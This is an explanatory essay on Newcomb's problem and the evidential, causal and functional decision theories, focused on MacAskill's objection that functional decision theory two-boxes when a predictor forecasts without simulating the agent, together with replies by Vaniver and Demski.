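# Does a predictor have to simulate an agent for its prediction to depend on her decision? MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory

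## What are Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories that answer it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational for someone with given beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In this problem, two principles of choice that seem harmless in everyday cases lead to opposite choices, and philosophers still disagree about which principle to give up.

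In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and otherwise left that box empty. Nothing can now change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

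| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed a restatement by Nozick in which the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) specify that the predictor got 99% of similar past predictions right. That figure is ambiguous. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses a version in which a psychologist has tried the experiment on a hundred people who took the extra thousand and a hundred who refused it, and predicted wrongly for one person in each group. The calculations below adopt this reading, on which the predictor is 99% accurate about one-boxers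 and 99% accurate about two-boxers.

Nozick set out an argument for each choice. The first is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so she will almost certainly get $1,000,000 if she takes one box and only $1,000 if she takes both. She should therefore take one. The second is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Philosophers call this second argument a dominance argument, because one option beats the other in every possible case. Of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory, and five recommended some form of cheating.

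Dominance arguments fail in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. Nozick considered and rejected a restriction that would block both this argument and the one for taking two boxes, which was to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states are the same given any choice the agent might make. He imagined a man who may have inherited a gene that both kills its carriers in their thirties and inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene, even though it cannot change whether he has it. Nozick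 called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares use a later case of the same kind, the smoking lesion problem, with stakes that match Newcomb's. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent must decide whether to smoke, and she can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

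Most people think she may as well smoke, because refraining would be evidence that her arteries are healthy but wouldn't make them any healthier. Yet the structure looks very similar to that of Newcomb's problem. There, something the agent's physical act cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the million, her act is strong evidence of how it was settled, and she can take a sure $1,000 either way.

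### Three rules for choosing

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability if she performs the act, then adds up the results. She picks the act with the highest total. The phrase "if she performs the act" has a different meaning in each theory.

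EDT says: choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected utility. The agent supposes that she has learned that she performed act *a*, and uses the probabilities she would then have. If P is probability and U(o) is the value of outcome *o*, then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where Σ means "add up over all the outcomes" and P(o | a), the probability of *o* given *a*, is P(o and a) divided by P(a). The division makes sense only if P(a) is above zero, so the agent must not be certain beforehand which act she will choose.

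CDT says: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares and Barnett all use, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The "do" marks an intervention. The agent starts from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. She sets her act to *a*, ignoring whatever would normally have caused it, and recalculates the probability of everything that can be reached by following arrows from the act. Everything else keeps its probability. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the contents of the box. No arrow leads from the act to the box, so intervening on the act doesn't change the probability that the box is full. Causal decision theorists have other formalisms, some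 of which use conditionals of the form "if I were to take one box, the box would be full", but these give the same answer here.

According to FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. A decision function is the mathematical mapping from what an agent knows and wants to what she does. More than one physical system can compute the same function, as two calculators can both add 2 and 2. FDT's formula resembles CDT's, except that the agent intervenes on the function's output instead of on her physical act. Whatever "subjunctively depends" on that output, in Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase, changes with it.

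### The 0.001 threshold

For Newcomb's problem the whole disagreement comes down to two numbers. Each theory has the agent imagine taking one box and imagine taking both. Let p1 be the chance that the opaque box is full in the hypothetical "I take one", and p2 the chance that it is full in the hypothetical "I take both". Counting a dollar as one unit of utility,

EU(one box) = p1 × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p2 × 1,001,000 + (1 − p2) × 1,000 = p2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

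One-boxing comes out ahead exactly when p1 × 1,000,000 is greater than p2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is to say when

p1 − p2 > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

The choice depends on how much the chance of a full box differs between the two hypotheticals, not on how high either chance is. An agent who thinks the box is almost certainly full whichever option she imagines should take both, as should one who thinks it is almost certainly empty. With these stakes, a change from 0.500 to 0.502 would be enough to justify taking only the opaque box. The threshold is low only because the visible sum is so small beside the hidden one. If the opaque box could hold no more than $2,000, the difference would have to exceed one half.

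For an EDT agent, p1 is the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box, which is 0.99, and p2 is the probability that it is full given that she takes both, which is 0.01. The difference is 0.98, far above the threshold. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one box.

For a CDT agent, p1 and p2 are equal because her choice has no causal influence on what is in the box. Whatever their common value p, two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, so she takes both boxes. She can accept that the predictor probably foresaw this and that she will probably go home with $1,000. She thinks that is unfortunate but gives her no reason to leave the visible money behind.

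For an FDT agent, the difference between p1 and p2 depends on how the prediction is related to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that in the standard problem the prediction depends on the function's output. When she imagines her function returning "one box", she must also imagine that the predictor foresaw it, so p1 is 0.99, p2 is 0.01 and she one-boxes. If the prediction did not depend on her function, it would stay fixed while she imagined different outputs. Her p1 and p2 would then be equal, as they are for the CDT agent, and she would take both boxes. If the dependence were weaker than in the standard problem, the difference would be between 0 and 0.98.

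We can also use the threshold to work out how accurate a predictor must be before an EDT agent will take one box. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Then p1 = r and p2 = 1 − r, so p1 − p2 = 2r − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when r exceeds 0.5005. The predictor therefore only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. Barnett points this out, and many of Gardner's correspondents had arrived at the same cut-off. Nozick added that it holds only if the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, and that it would be different for someone who cares less about each further dollar.

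It also holds only for a predictor who is equally accurate on both choices. If 99 out of every 100 people take one box, a predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody is right 99% of the time. But the box is then full for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so p1 and p2 are both 1, their difference is 0, and an EDT agent who knows how the predictor works takes both boxes.

### One-boxing and smoking

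The same arithmetic applies to the smoking lesion problem. Here p1 is the chance of escaping cancer in the hypothetical "I refrain" and p2 is the chance in the hypothetical "I smoke". Since the stakes are the same, refraining is better exactly when p1 − p2 exceeds 0.001. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model for the EDT agent, the people who smoke are exactly those with the lesion, so the conditional probabilities are again 0.99 and 0.01.

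| | p1 − p2 in Newcomb's problem | Choice | p1 − p2 in the smoking lesion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.98 | One box | 0.98 | Refrain |
| CDT | 0 | Both boxes | 0 | Smoke |
| FDT | 0.98, if the prediction depends on the decision function | One box | 0, because the cancer does not | Smoke |

In their standard forms, EDT and CDT each treat the two cases alike. Some defenders of EDT use the "tickle defence" to argue that their theory permits smoking. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two cases alike, either by two-boxing and smoking or by one-boxing and refraining.

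The reason to want a different combination is that someone who faced both problems many times would do best, on average, by taking one box and smoking. One-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000, while people who refrain from smoking give up $1,000 worth of enjoyment and are no healthier for it. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" in *Why Aincha Rich*. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that a rational person is not at fault for never being offered the million. An agent who is already standing in front of the boxes chooses between some fixed amount and that amount plus $1,000.

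Yudkowsky argued earlier that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in a way that should matter even to a CDT agent. Suppose she is offered two binding contracts, one to take a single box, which comes into force before the predictor makes the forecast, and one not to smoke, which comes into force before the cancer spreads. She will sign the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box, but refuse the second, because it does not improve her chances of survival. This is good evidence that a predictor and a lesion are different sorts of thing, but it does not settle what she should do if she signed nothing and the forecast has already been made. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, causal decision theorists can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance and still irrational to one-box when the time comes.

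FDT is meant to make the contract unnecessary. Its agent one-boxes and smokes by a single rule, because she lets the prediction vary with the output of her decision function and holds the cancer fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion is contrived and recommend that philosophers abandon it, but they need the same contrast between predictors and lesions in other cases. An EDT agent needs only a correlation between her act and the forecast to one-box, and a CDT agent is not swayed by any forecast that her act does not cause. An FDT agent has to consider whether the forecast varies with her decision or stays fixed like the lesion. That depends on how the predictor made the forecast, and so does whether her p1 − p2 exceeds 0.001.

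## What did Yudkowsky and Soares say a predictor must do?

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence in two ways, which set different requirements for a predictor. They define it as holding when two physical systems compute the same function, so that the behaviour of both depends on that function. But they also describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem as building a representation of the agent and basing its forecast on the properties of that representation. This is a weaker condition, because a predictor can represent a function without computing it.

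### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the definition with two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the machines differ in design and are on opposite sides of the world. The calculators agree because they are computing the same sum, which has only one answer, and not because either affects the other.

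Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' agreement doesn't depend on a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one of them on the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic for themselves. The two machines then have no relevant history in common, but they still agree. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they describe both machines as depending on a function only to keep the exposition simple, and that they take no view on what sort of thing a function is.

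Next they imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. What she writes causally depends on the display. They say it also subjunctively depends on the display, because if the calculator had displayed something different, she would have written something different. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

The scribe doesn't add, though. She would copy a wrong answer as readily as a right one. If her writing still depends on the calculator's output, then computing the same function can't be necessary for subjunctive dependence. The definition is consistent with this, since it covers only systems that do compute the same function. For the scribe, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a counterfactual test of whether she would have written something different if the calculator's output had been different.

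Their last example fails the test. The calculator in Paris is pink, and another one in Tokyo is pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mere statistical correlation, and they also describe the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem as "merely statistical".

These are different kinds of correlation. Nothing explains the match between the two pink calculators, so it gives us no reason to expect a third to be pink. The lesion causes both the love of smoking and the cancer, so the same correlation should turn up in the next thousand patients. If both calculators had come from a factory that dyes everything pink, their match would also have a common cause, but buying a green one in Paris would still have made no difference in Tokyo. So a correlation can be lasting and very useful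 for forecasting and still be merely statistical in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. A predictor that relied on some trait of the agent would normally be using a correlation like the lesion's, not a coincidence.

### Computing a function and representing it

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other. The definition applies to them directly because both compute the same decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function" as the agent but contains an accurate mental representation of that function, so in effect she has a twin inside the predictor's mind. They allow the representation to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

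Of these three, only the simulation plainly computes the agent's function. It takes her situation as input, goes through her reasoning or something equivalent, and returns a choice. Notes on paper, such as "distrusts strangers, never leaves money on the table", compute nothing by themselves, so the predictor would have to reason from them to a forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think that good reasoning from an accurate representation must arrive at whatever the agent's function returns, just as a calculator of a different design must arrive at the same sum. They write that the prediction and the act are "logically constrained to be equivalent" insofar as the predictor made no errors. Their idea is plausible if the notes record how the agent decides, but much less so if they only record what she is like. In the first case, we could say that the predictor is computing her function after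 all, at least for this one input. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much of the decision process a representation must capture to count as a representation of her decision function.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, then, simulating the agent is enough to make the prediction depend on her decision, but the representation can take other forms. They introduce the representation as something "we can assume" about the predictor in Newcomb's problem, not as a condition that every predictor must meet.

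Other statements of the theory vary in strictness. In *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) post announcing its researchers' paper, an FDT agent reasons that the predictor is "somehow computing the same decision function I am". The post also describes a blackmailer who sends a letter only after forecasting whether the agent would pay. The agent concludes that because the forecast is reliable, the blackmailer must be computing her decision function. The letter concerns a possible termite infestation, and the termites are not computing her function, so she treats the infestation as fixed.

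Soares and Levinstein were equally strict in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). In the title problem, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. In a variant where she can also buy a coin to randomise her choice, they wrote that Death runs "a copy or near copy" of her decision procedure. They concluded that good predictors in general use the same decision procedures as the people they predict, or similar ones.

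Levinstein and Soares (2020) later relaxed this requirement in the revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. According to the journal manuscript, Death need not run a copy of anyone. He might look up the agent's location in an appointment book without knowing anything about how she decides. If he is reliable, his decision depends on the output of her algorithm "regardless of the means he employs". Read literally, this requires only that the predictor be reliable, not that he represent her decision function himself.

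But the same manuscript has an example in which reliability isn't enough. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes only by eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will see that the prediction doesn't depend on her algorithm, so she will take both boxes. Yet this predictor is right about blue-eyed people 99% of the time, as often as the predictor in the standard problem.

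The two passages are consistent only if "reliable" means more than having a high success rate. Presumably a predictor is reliable if its forecast would still have been right had the agent decided differently, and the eye-colour predictor's would not have been. This reading fits both cases, but it nearly amounts to saying that the forecast depends on her decision. We couldn't then use reliability to establish the dependence, because we would have to know about the dependence before calling the predictor reliable. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that FDT theorists need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

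### The formula and the graph

Once the agent knows what depends on her decision function, FDT gives her an exact procedure. For each act *a* she calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × U(o),

where P is her probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on those two inputs. In problems where she observes something before choosing, her observations are a third input. This output takes the place of the physical act in CDT's formula.

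The agent's model has to include a variable for the result of the calculation she is carrying out, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she needs only a name for the result, not its value. They cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build data structures containing accurate representations of themselves.

The FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem is like the CDT agent's, except that the function's output replaces her predisposition at the top. Arrows run from this output to her act and to the prediction, which determines whether the opaque box is full.

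To imagine taking one box, the FDT agent sets the top node to "one box" and follows the arrows down. Her act becomes one-boxing. She allows the predictor a 1% chance of error, so the probability that it predicts "one box" and fills the opaque box is 0.99. She then sets the top node to "both boxes" instead. Her act becomes two-boxing, and the probability that the opaque box is full drops to 0.01. One-boxing has the higher expected value, so her function returns "one box".

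Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that once the agent has worked all this out, she is 99% sure that the box is full, so she should now take both. They reply that her confidence depends on her function returning "one box". To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine the function returning something else, and in that hypothetical she is no longer confident that the box is full.

If the predictor's model is imperfect, or the agent's choices are partly random, the link is weaker but doesn't disappear. A cosmic ray might corrupt one of two calculators, but each display would still be a good guide to the other. We can put a number on the weakening with a simple model. Suppose that with probability q the predictor reads its forecast off a perfect model of the agent, and that otherwise it makes a guess that has nothing to do with her decision function. Let g be the chance that such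 a guess is "one box". The probabilities of a full box in the two hypotheticals are

p1 = q + (1 − q) × g

p2 = (1 − q) × g,

and so p1 − p2 = q. The guesses cancel out. If q is 0.98 and the guesses are coin tosses, the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, as in the standard problem. If q is only 0.002, the difference is still above the threshold of 0.001 and the FDT agent still takes one box. If q is 0, she takes both boxes, however often the guesses turn out to be right.

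### Why the lesion gets no arrow

The graph for the smoking lesion problem is more complicated, because the lesion affects what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she enjoys smoking if she has the lesion and mildly dislikes it if she doesn't. Each set of preferences has its own decision function, and she can't tell which one she is running. The graph has an arrow from the lesion to her act, because the lesion determines which function controls the act. The lesion's effects also lead to the cancer.

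No arrow runs from the lesion to the output of either function, because a lesion can change which function a brain computes but not what a given function returns for a given input, any more than it can change the sum of 6288 and 1048. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes this point about a similar problem, in which a lesion makes people both more willing to shoot a despot and more likely to miss.

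There is also no arrow from either function to the cancer. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, whether the cancer appears doesn't depend on any evaluation of the agent's future decisions. When an agent who enjoys smoking imagines her function returning "refrain", her probability of having the lesion stays the same, and so does her probability of dying. The expected value of smoking is higher by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, which is the probability that the function she is imagining controls her act.

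If the only arrow left is the one to the act, FDT gives the same advice as CDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states this as a general rule for any problem in which only the agent's action depends on her decision function. It adds that Newcomb's problem is an exception because the predictor makes its prediction by analysing how the agent makes decisions.

### Who draws the arrow?

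The agent can't always tell from her probabilities whether the arrow belongs in her graph. Yudkowsky and Soares take their EDT agent's probabilities for Newcomb's problem and rename the variables to get those for the smoking lesion problem, leaving the numbers unchanged. "Predisposition" becomes "lesion", "prediction" becomes "cancer", and a full box becomes survival. An FDT agent still treats the two problems differently, because her graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow that her graph for the smoking lesion problem lacks.

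FDT does not specify whether she should draw that arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the graph is an input to their theory, just as a causal graph is an input to CDT. The comparison is reasonable, but causal decision theorists can use Pearl's account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that no one has yet given a similar formal account for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT and are not certain that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

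One obstacle is that we can't run the most direct kind of experiment. We can flip a switch to find out whether it controls a lamp, but we can't make a mathematical function return a different output for the same input and then check whether a prediction has changed. Levinstein and Soares suggest in their footnote that an agent can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. This may help if she knows a good deal about how the predictor works, but not if all she has is a set of numbers that fits both a predictor and a lesion.

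The agent faces the same obstacle when she reasons. If her function returns "one box" on her inputs, it does so by logical necessity. When she asks what would happen if it returned "both boxes", that is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so logic alone can't tell her that the box would be empty rather than full.

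Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to define an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent a world in which that sentence is true. The agent could then have worked out for herself whether the prediction would change. They did not know how to define one, so they require the graph as an input instead.

They also considered avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor bases its forecast on the function she actually has. For the forecast to change with her choice, she would have to imagine all the predictors of her actual function forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which brings back the counterpossible.

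Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, though they think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to handle narrow counterpossibles about how a particular prediction would change if her function had a different output. People already seem to do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

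In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares said that he and his colleagues knew how to respect these wider dependencies in many simple cases, but not yet in general. Levinstein and Soares also needed, but lacked, a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Without it, there is no general way to treat a predictor that runs a rough approximation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares thought the dependencies were clear in all the problems they discussed. They are certainly clear when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, and fairly clear when it looks only at the colour of her eyes.

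## What is MacAskill's objection, and what would it show if it succeeds?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that a predictor can forecast an agent's choice without simulating her or representing her decision function, and that an FDT agent who faces such a predictor will take both boxes. He published the essay on LessWrong, a forum where FDT has many supporters, because academic decision theorists had said little publicly about the theory. He cautioned that he was not much of a decision theorist and that the essay was sloppier than a philosophy paper. This argument takes up one section, and elsewhere he objects that FDT gives bizarre advice in other problems, that its advice can flip after a tiny change in the predictor, and that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running.

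MacAskill gives three examples of how a predictor might work. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows which the agent is. Perhaps the predictor knows how she has acted before. Or perhaps the predictor has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick it up. He says that none of these predictors is plausibly doing anything like running the agent's algorithm. (He writes "algorithm" where Yudkowsky and Soares usually write "decision function", but nothing in this argument turns on the difference.)

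### The argument step by step

1. Any predictor who does better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.
2. Most ways of doing better than chance involve neither running the agent's algorithm nor representing it.
3. If a predictor neither runs nor represents the agent's algorithm, FDT treats the correlation between forecast and choice as merely statistical.
4. An FDT agent ignores merely statistical correlations, as a CDT agent does, and so takes both boxes.
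5. Therefore an FDT agent takes both boxes in most Newcomb problems.
6. The intuition that one should take one box in Newcomb problems was the motivation for FDT.
7. Therefore, in most Newcomb problems, FDT does not give the answer that motivated it.

"Better than chance" needs a definition that excludes a predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody in a population of one-boxers. David Lewis supplied one when he argued, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), that each prisoner in that dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. Let A be the agent's degree of belief that the predictor is right given that she takes the thousand, and B her degree of belief that it is right given that she leaves it. Lewis takes the average of the two. In terms of the chances of a full box, B is p1 and A is 1 − p2, so

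p1 − p2 = A + B − 1 = 2 × (average of A and B) − 1.

Let A be the predictor's accuracy on two-boxers, B the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers, and r the ratio of the thousand to the million. An EDT agent takes one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than r. This happens when the average of A and B exceeds (1 + r)/2, or 0.5005. A predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody has an A of 0 and a B of 1. The average is one half, which falls below the threshold however many one-boxers there are.

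Under this definition, MacAskill is right that a weak predictor is enough, as long as the agent herself thinks the predictor meets the threshold. An agent who knows her own nationality might not think so, because she can already work out the forecast from her nationality, and her choice may give her no further evidence about it.

MacAskill doesn't explain how to count ways of predicting, so it is unclear what he means by "most" of them. There are probably many crude methods and only a few very accurate ones, so most methods might avoid simulation even if most accurate predictors used it. The step from "most methods" to "most Newcomb problems" also assumes that every method counts equally. But his objection doesn't depend on "most". Even one clear Newcomb problem in which the predictor doesn't represent the agent and FDT gives the wrong answer would show that FDT does not capture the general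 case for one-boxing.

His three examples also differ, so a defender of FDT could give different answers about them. The agent's nationality is a fact about a group she belongs to, her past conduct is a record of her own decisions, and the green paint influences her choice as well as helping the predictor forecast it.

The step from "neither runs nor represents" to "merely statistical" depends most on interpretation. MacAskill defines an FDT agent as one who attends to correlations with events that would be different in the logically impossible worlds where her algorithm has a different output. This definition doesn't mention running or representing anything. He says only that treating his cases as mere correlation is "the most natural interpretation" of the theory. That is a fair reading of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares reach the same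 result in a similar case, where their FDT agent takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by eye colour.

A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* offered another interpretation in the comments on MacAskill's essay, posting as Vaniver. According to Vaniver, simulation is only one realistic way to make a prediction depend on a decision, and FDT can handle others, as long as the predictor uses features that the agent can control through her decision. Vaniver thought nationality was not such a feature, so the agent should take both boxes against a predictor who uses it. Vaniver therefore agrees with MacAskill about what an FDT agent does in the nationality case, though they disagree about what FDT requires in general.

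### Three ways out

One of the three replies MacAskill considers is to relax the requirement, so that the predictor only needs to run an algorithm similar to the agent's. He answers that this wouldn't help, because his predictors don't run such an algorithm either. One of them may know only whether the agent is English or Scottish.

Under a generous notion of similarity, very different things can count as replicas of an agent. Lewis described predicting someone by putting a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, another person in the same predicament, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Lewis thought that even a poor replica might have some predictive power.

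All of these replicas make a choice or go through a process with the same structure, while a nationality does neither. But someone must have discovered that Scots tend to take one box, presumably by watching some Scots choose. Each of those Scots was a poor replica of the agent in Lewis's sense, so a defender of FDT could try to use them to bring the nationality case under the theory. She would still have to explain why their choices, and the prediction based on them, would have been different if the agent's function had returned something else. On the face of it, they would have been the same.

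The defender could instead insist that the forecast depends on the agent's decision even though the predictor runs nothing similar to her algorithm. MacAskill replies that we have no way of assessing this, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no account of the counterfactuals that define the dependence. He thinks this is worse than the open problem they acknowledge, because without such an account nobody can say what FDT recommends even in its core examples. He concludes that FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory.

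He adds that the most plausible way to fill the gap would give results that Yudkowsky and Soares don't want. Suppose we imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics as a whole is radically different there, or a contradiction holds and every mathematical statement follows from it. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so MacAskill imagines this world without atoms, electrons, or anything of value. An agent who imagined her function returning a different output would then be imagining a worthless world, not one in which a box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this method, but they have no precise alternative.

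Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay that CDT is equally a promissory note, since it too takes its graph as given. He admitted that the difficulty of defining FDT's counterfactuals would seem damning if another approach could avoid it, but he thought none could. Part of his reason was that physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent's counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical too. Another commenter objected that physical systems have well-defined causal counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if the state of the system suddenly changed. Demski withdrew the argument from physics and agreed that one has to say more than "physics is math". MacAskill can therefore still hold that the problem is worse for FDT than for CDT.

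The complaint about missing counterfactuals causes some trouble for the rest of MacAskill's argument, because if nobody can say what FDT recommends, he can't be sure that an FDT agent takes both boxes in most Newcomb problems. He can avoid the inconsistency by presenting FDT's supporters with a dilemma. Either they accept the most natural interpretation of the theory and get advice they don't want, or they choose another and get no definite advice until someone works out the counterfactuals.

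The remaining reply, which Demski had also suggested, is to accept that the agent should take both boxes in these cases. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its initial motivation, because the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

### What the argument does not claim

MacAskill claims that a predictor can use facts such as an agent's nationality or past conduct to forecast what she will do. He does not claim that such a forecast subjunctively depends on her decision, only that FDT gives us no way to tell whether it does. Anyone who believes that it does needs a separate argument.

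MacAskill describes the problem as FDT failing to recommend one-boxing, the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares want. He doesn't give his own verdict on Newcomb's problem in this argument, but a CDT agent takes both boxes, and he prefers a version of CDT that he calls global CDT. It judges acts, characters and dispositions each by their causal effects. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

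One commenter on MacAskill's essay called the argument incorrect because two-boxing is obviously the right decision if nationality determines what is in the box. MacAskill can agree that two-boxing is right in that case. The commenter still has to explain why the reasons for one-boxing against other predictors don't apply there.

If the argument succeeds, its implications depend on one's view of Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks an accurate forecast is reason enough to take one box should conclude that FDT gives the wrong answer whenever the predictor relies on mere correlation. EDT would suit her better, though she would then have to address the smoking lesion problem. Someone who always takes both boxes would learn that FDT is wrong less often than she thought, since it would agree with CDT in most cases. Someone who thinks one-boxing makes sense only when the forecast depends on her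 decision function could keep FDT, but couldn't recommend it to others as the theory on which one-boxing is right in Newcomb problems generally.

### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski defended this last position by distinguishing two kinds of Newcomb problem. In an evidential Newcomb problem, the agent's choice is evidence about what the predictor forecast, while in a functional one, the forecast depends on her decision function. The standard Newcomb problem meets both definitions.

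Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be functional without being evidential. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is in the box before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, while an FDT agent takes one. Demski reasoned that there should also be problems that are evidential without being functional, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to take both boxes in them.

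| | The forecast depends on her decision function | The forecast does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is evidence about the forecast | Standard Newcomb: EDT and FDT agents take one box | Nationality, on MacAskill's interpretation: an EDT agent takes one box, an FDT agent takes both |
| Her choice is not evidence about the forecast | Transparent Newcomb: an EDT agent takes both boxes, an FDT agent takes one | A predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody: both agents take both boxes |

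The nationality case belongs in the upper row only if the agent's choice still gives her information after she accounts for what she knows about herself.

In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between smoking and cancer is already evidential but not functional. Demski therefore didn't have to invent a new kind of exception for MacAskill's cases, although they involve a forecast instead of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking, so they always meant it to ignore some correlations, and MacAskill's account of their motivation is incomplete. But they may not have wanted it to ignore the correlation in his cases, since they could have hoped to distinguish predictors of every kind from lesions.

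Demski was sympathetic to the objection. He thought it "not so clear that we want to one-box" when the predictor's methods are as weak as those in MacAskill's examples, but he agreed that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than its supporters would like. Formal models of similar theories have this fault in problems called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before she chooses. She treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes, so a predictor who understands this about her leaves the opaque box empty.

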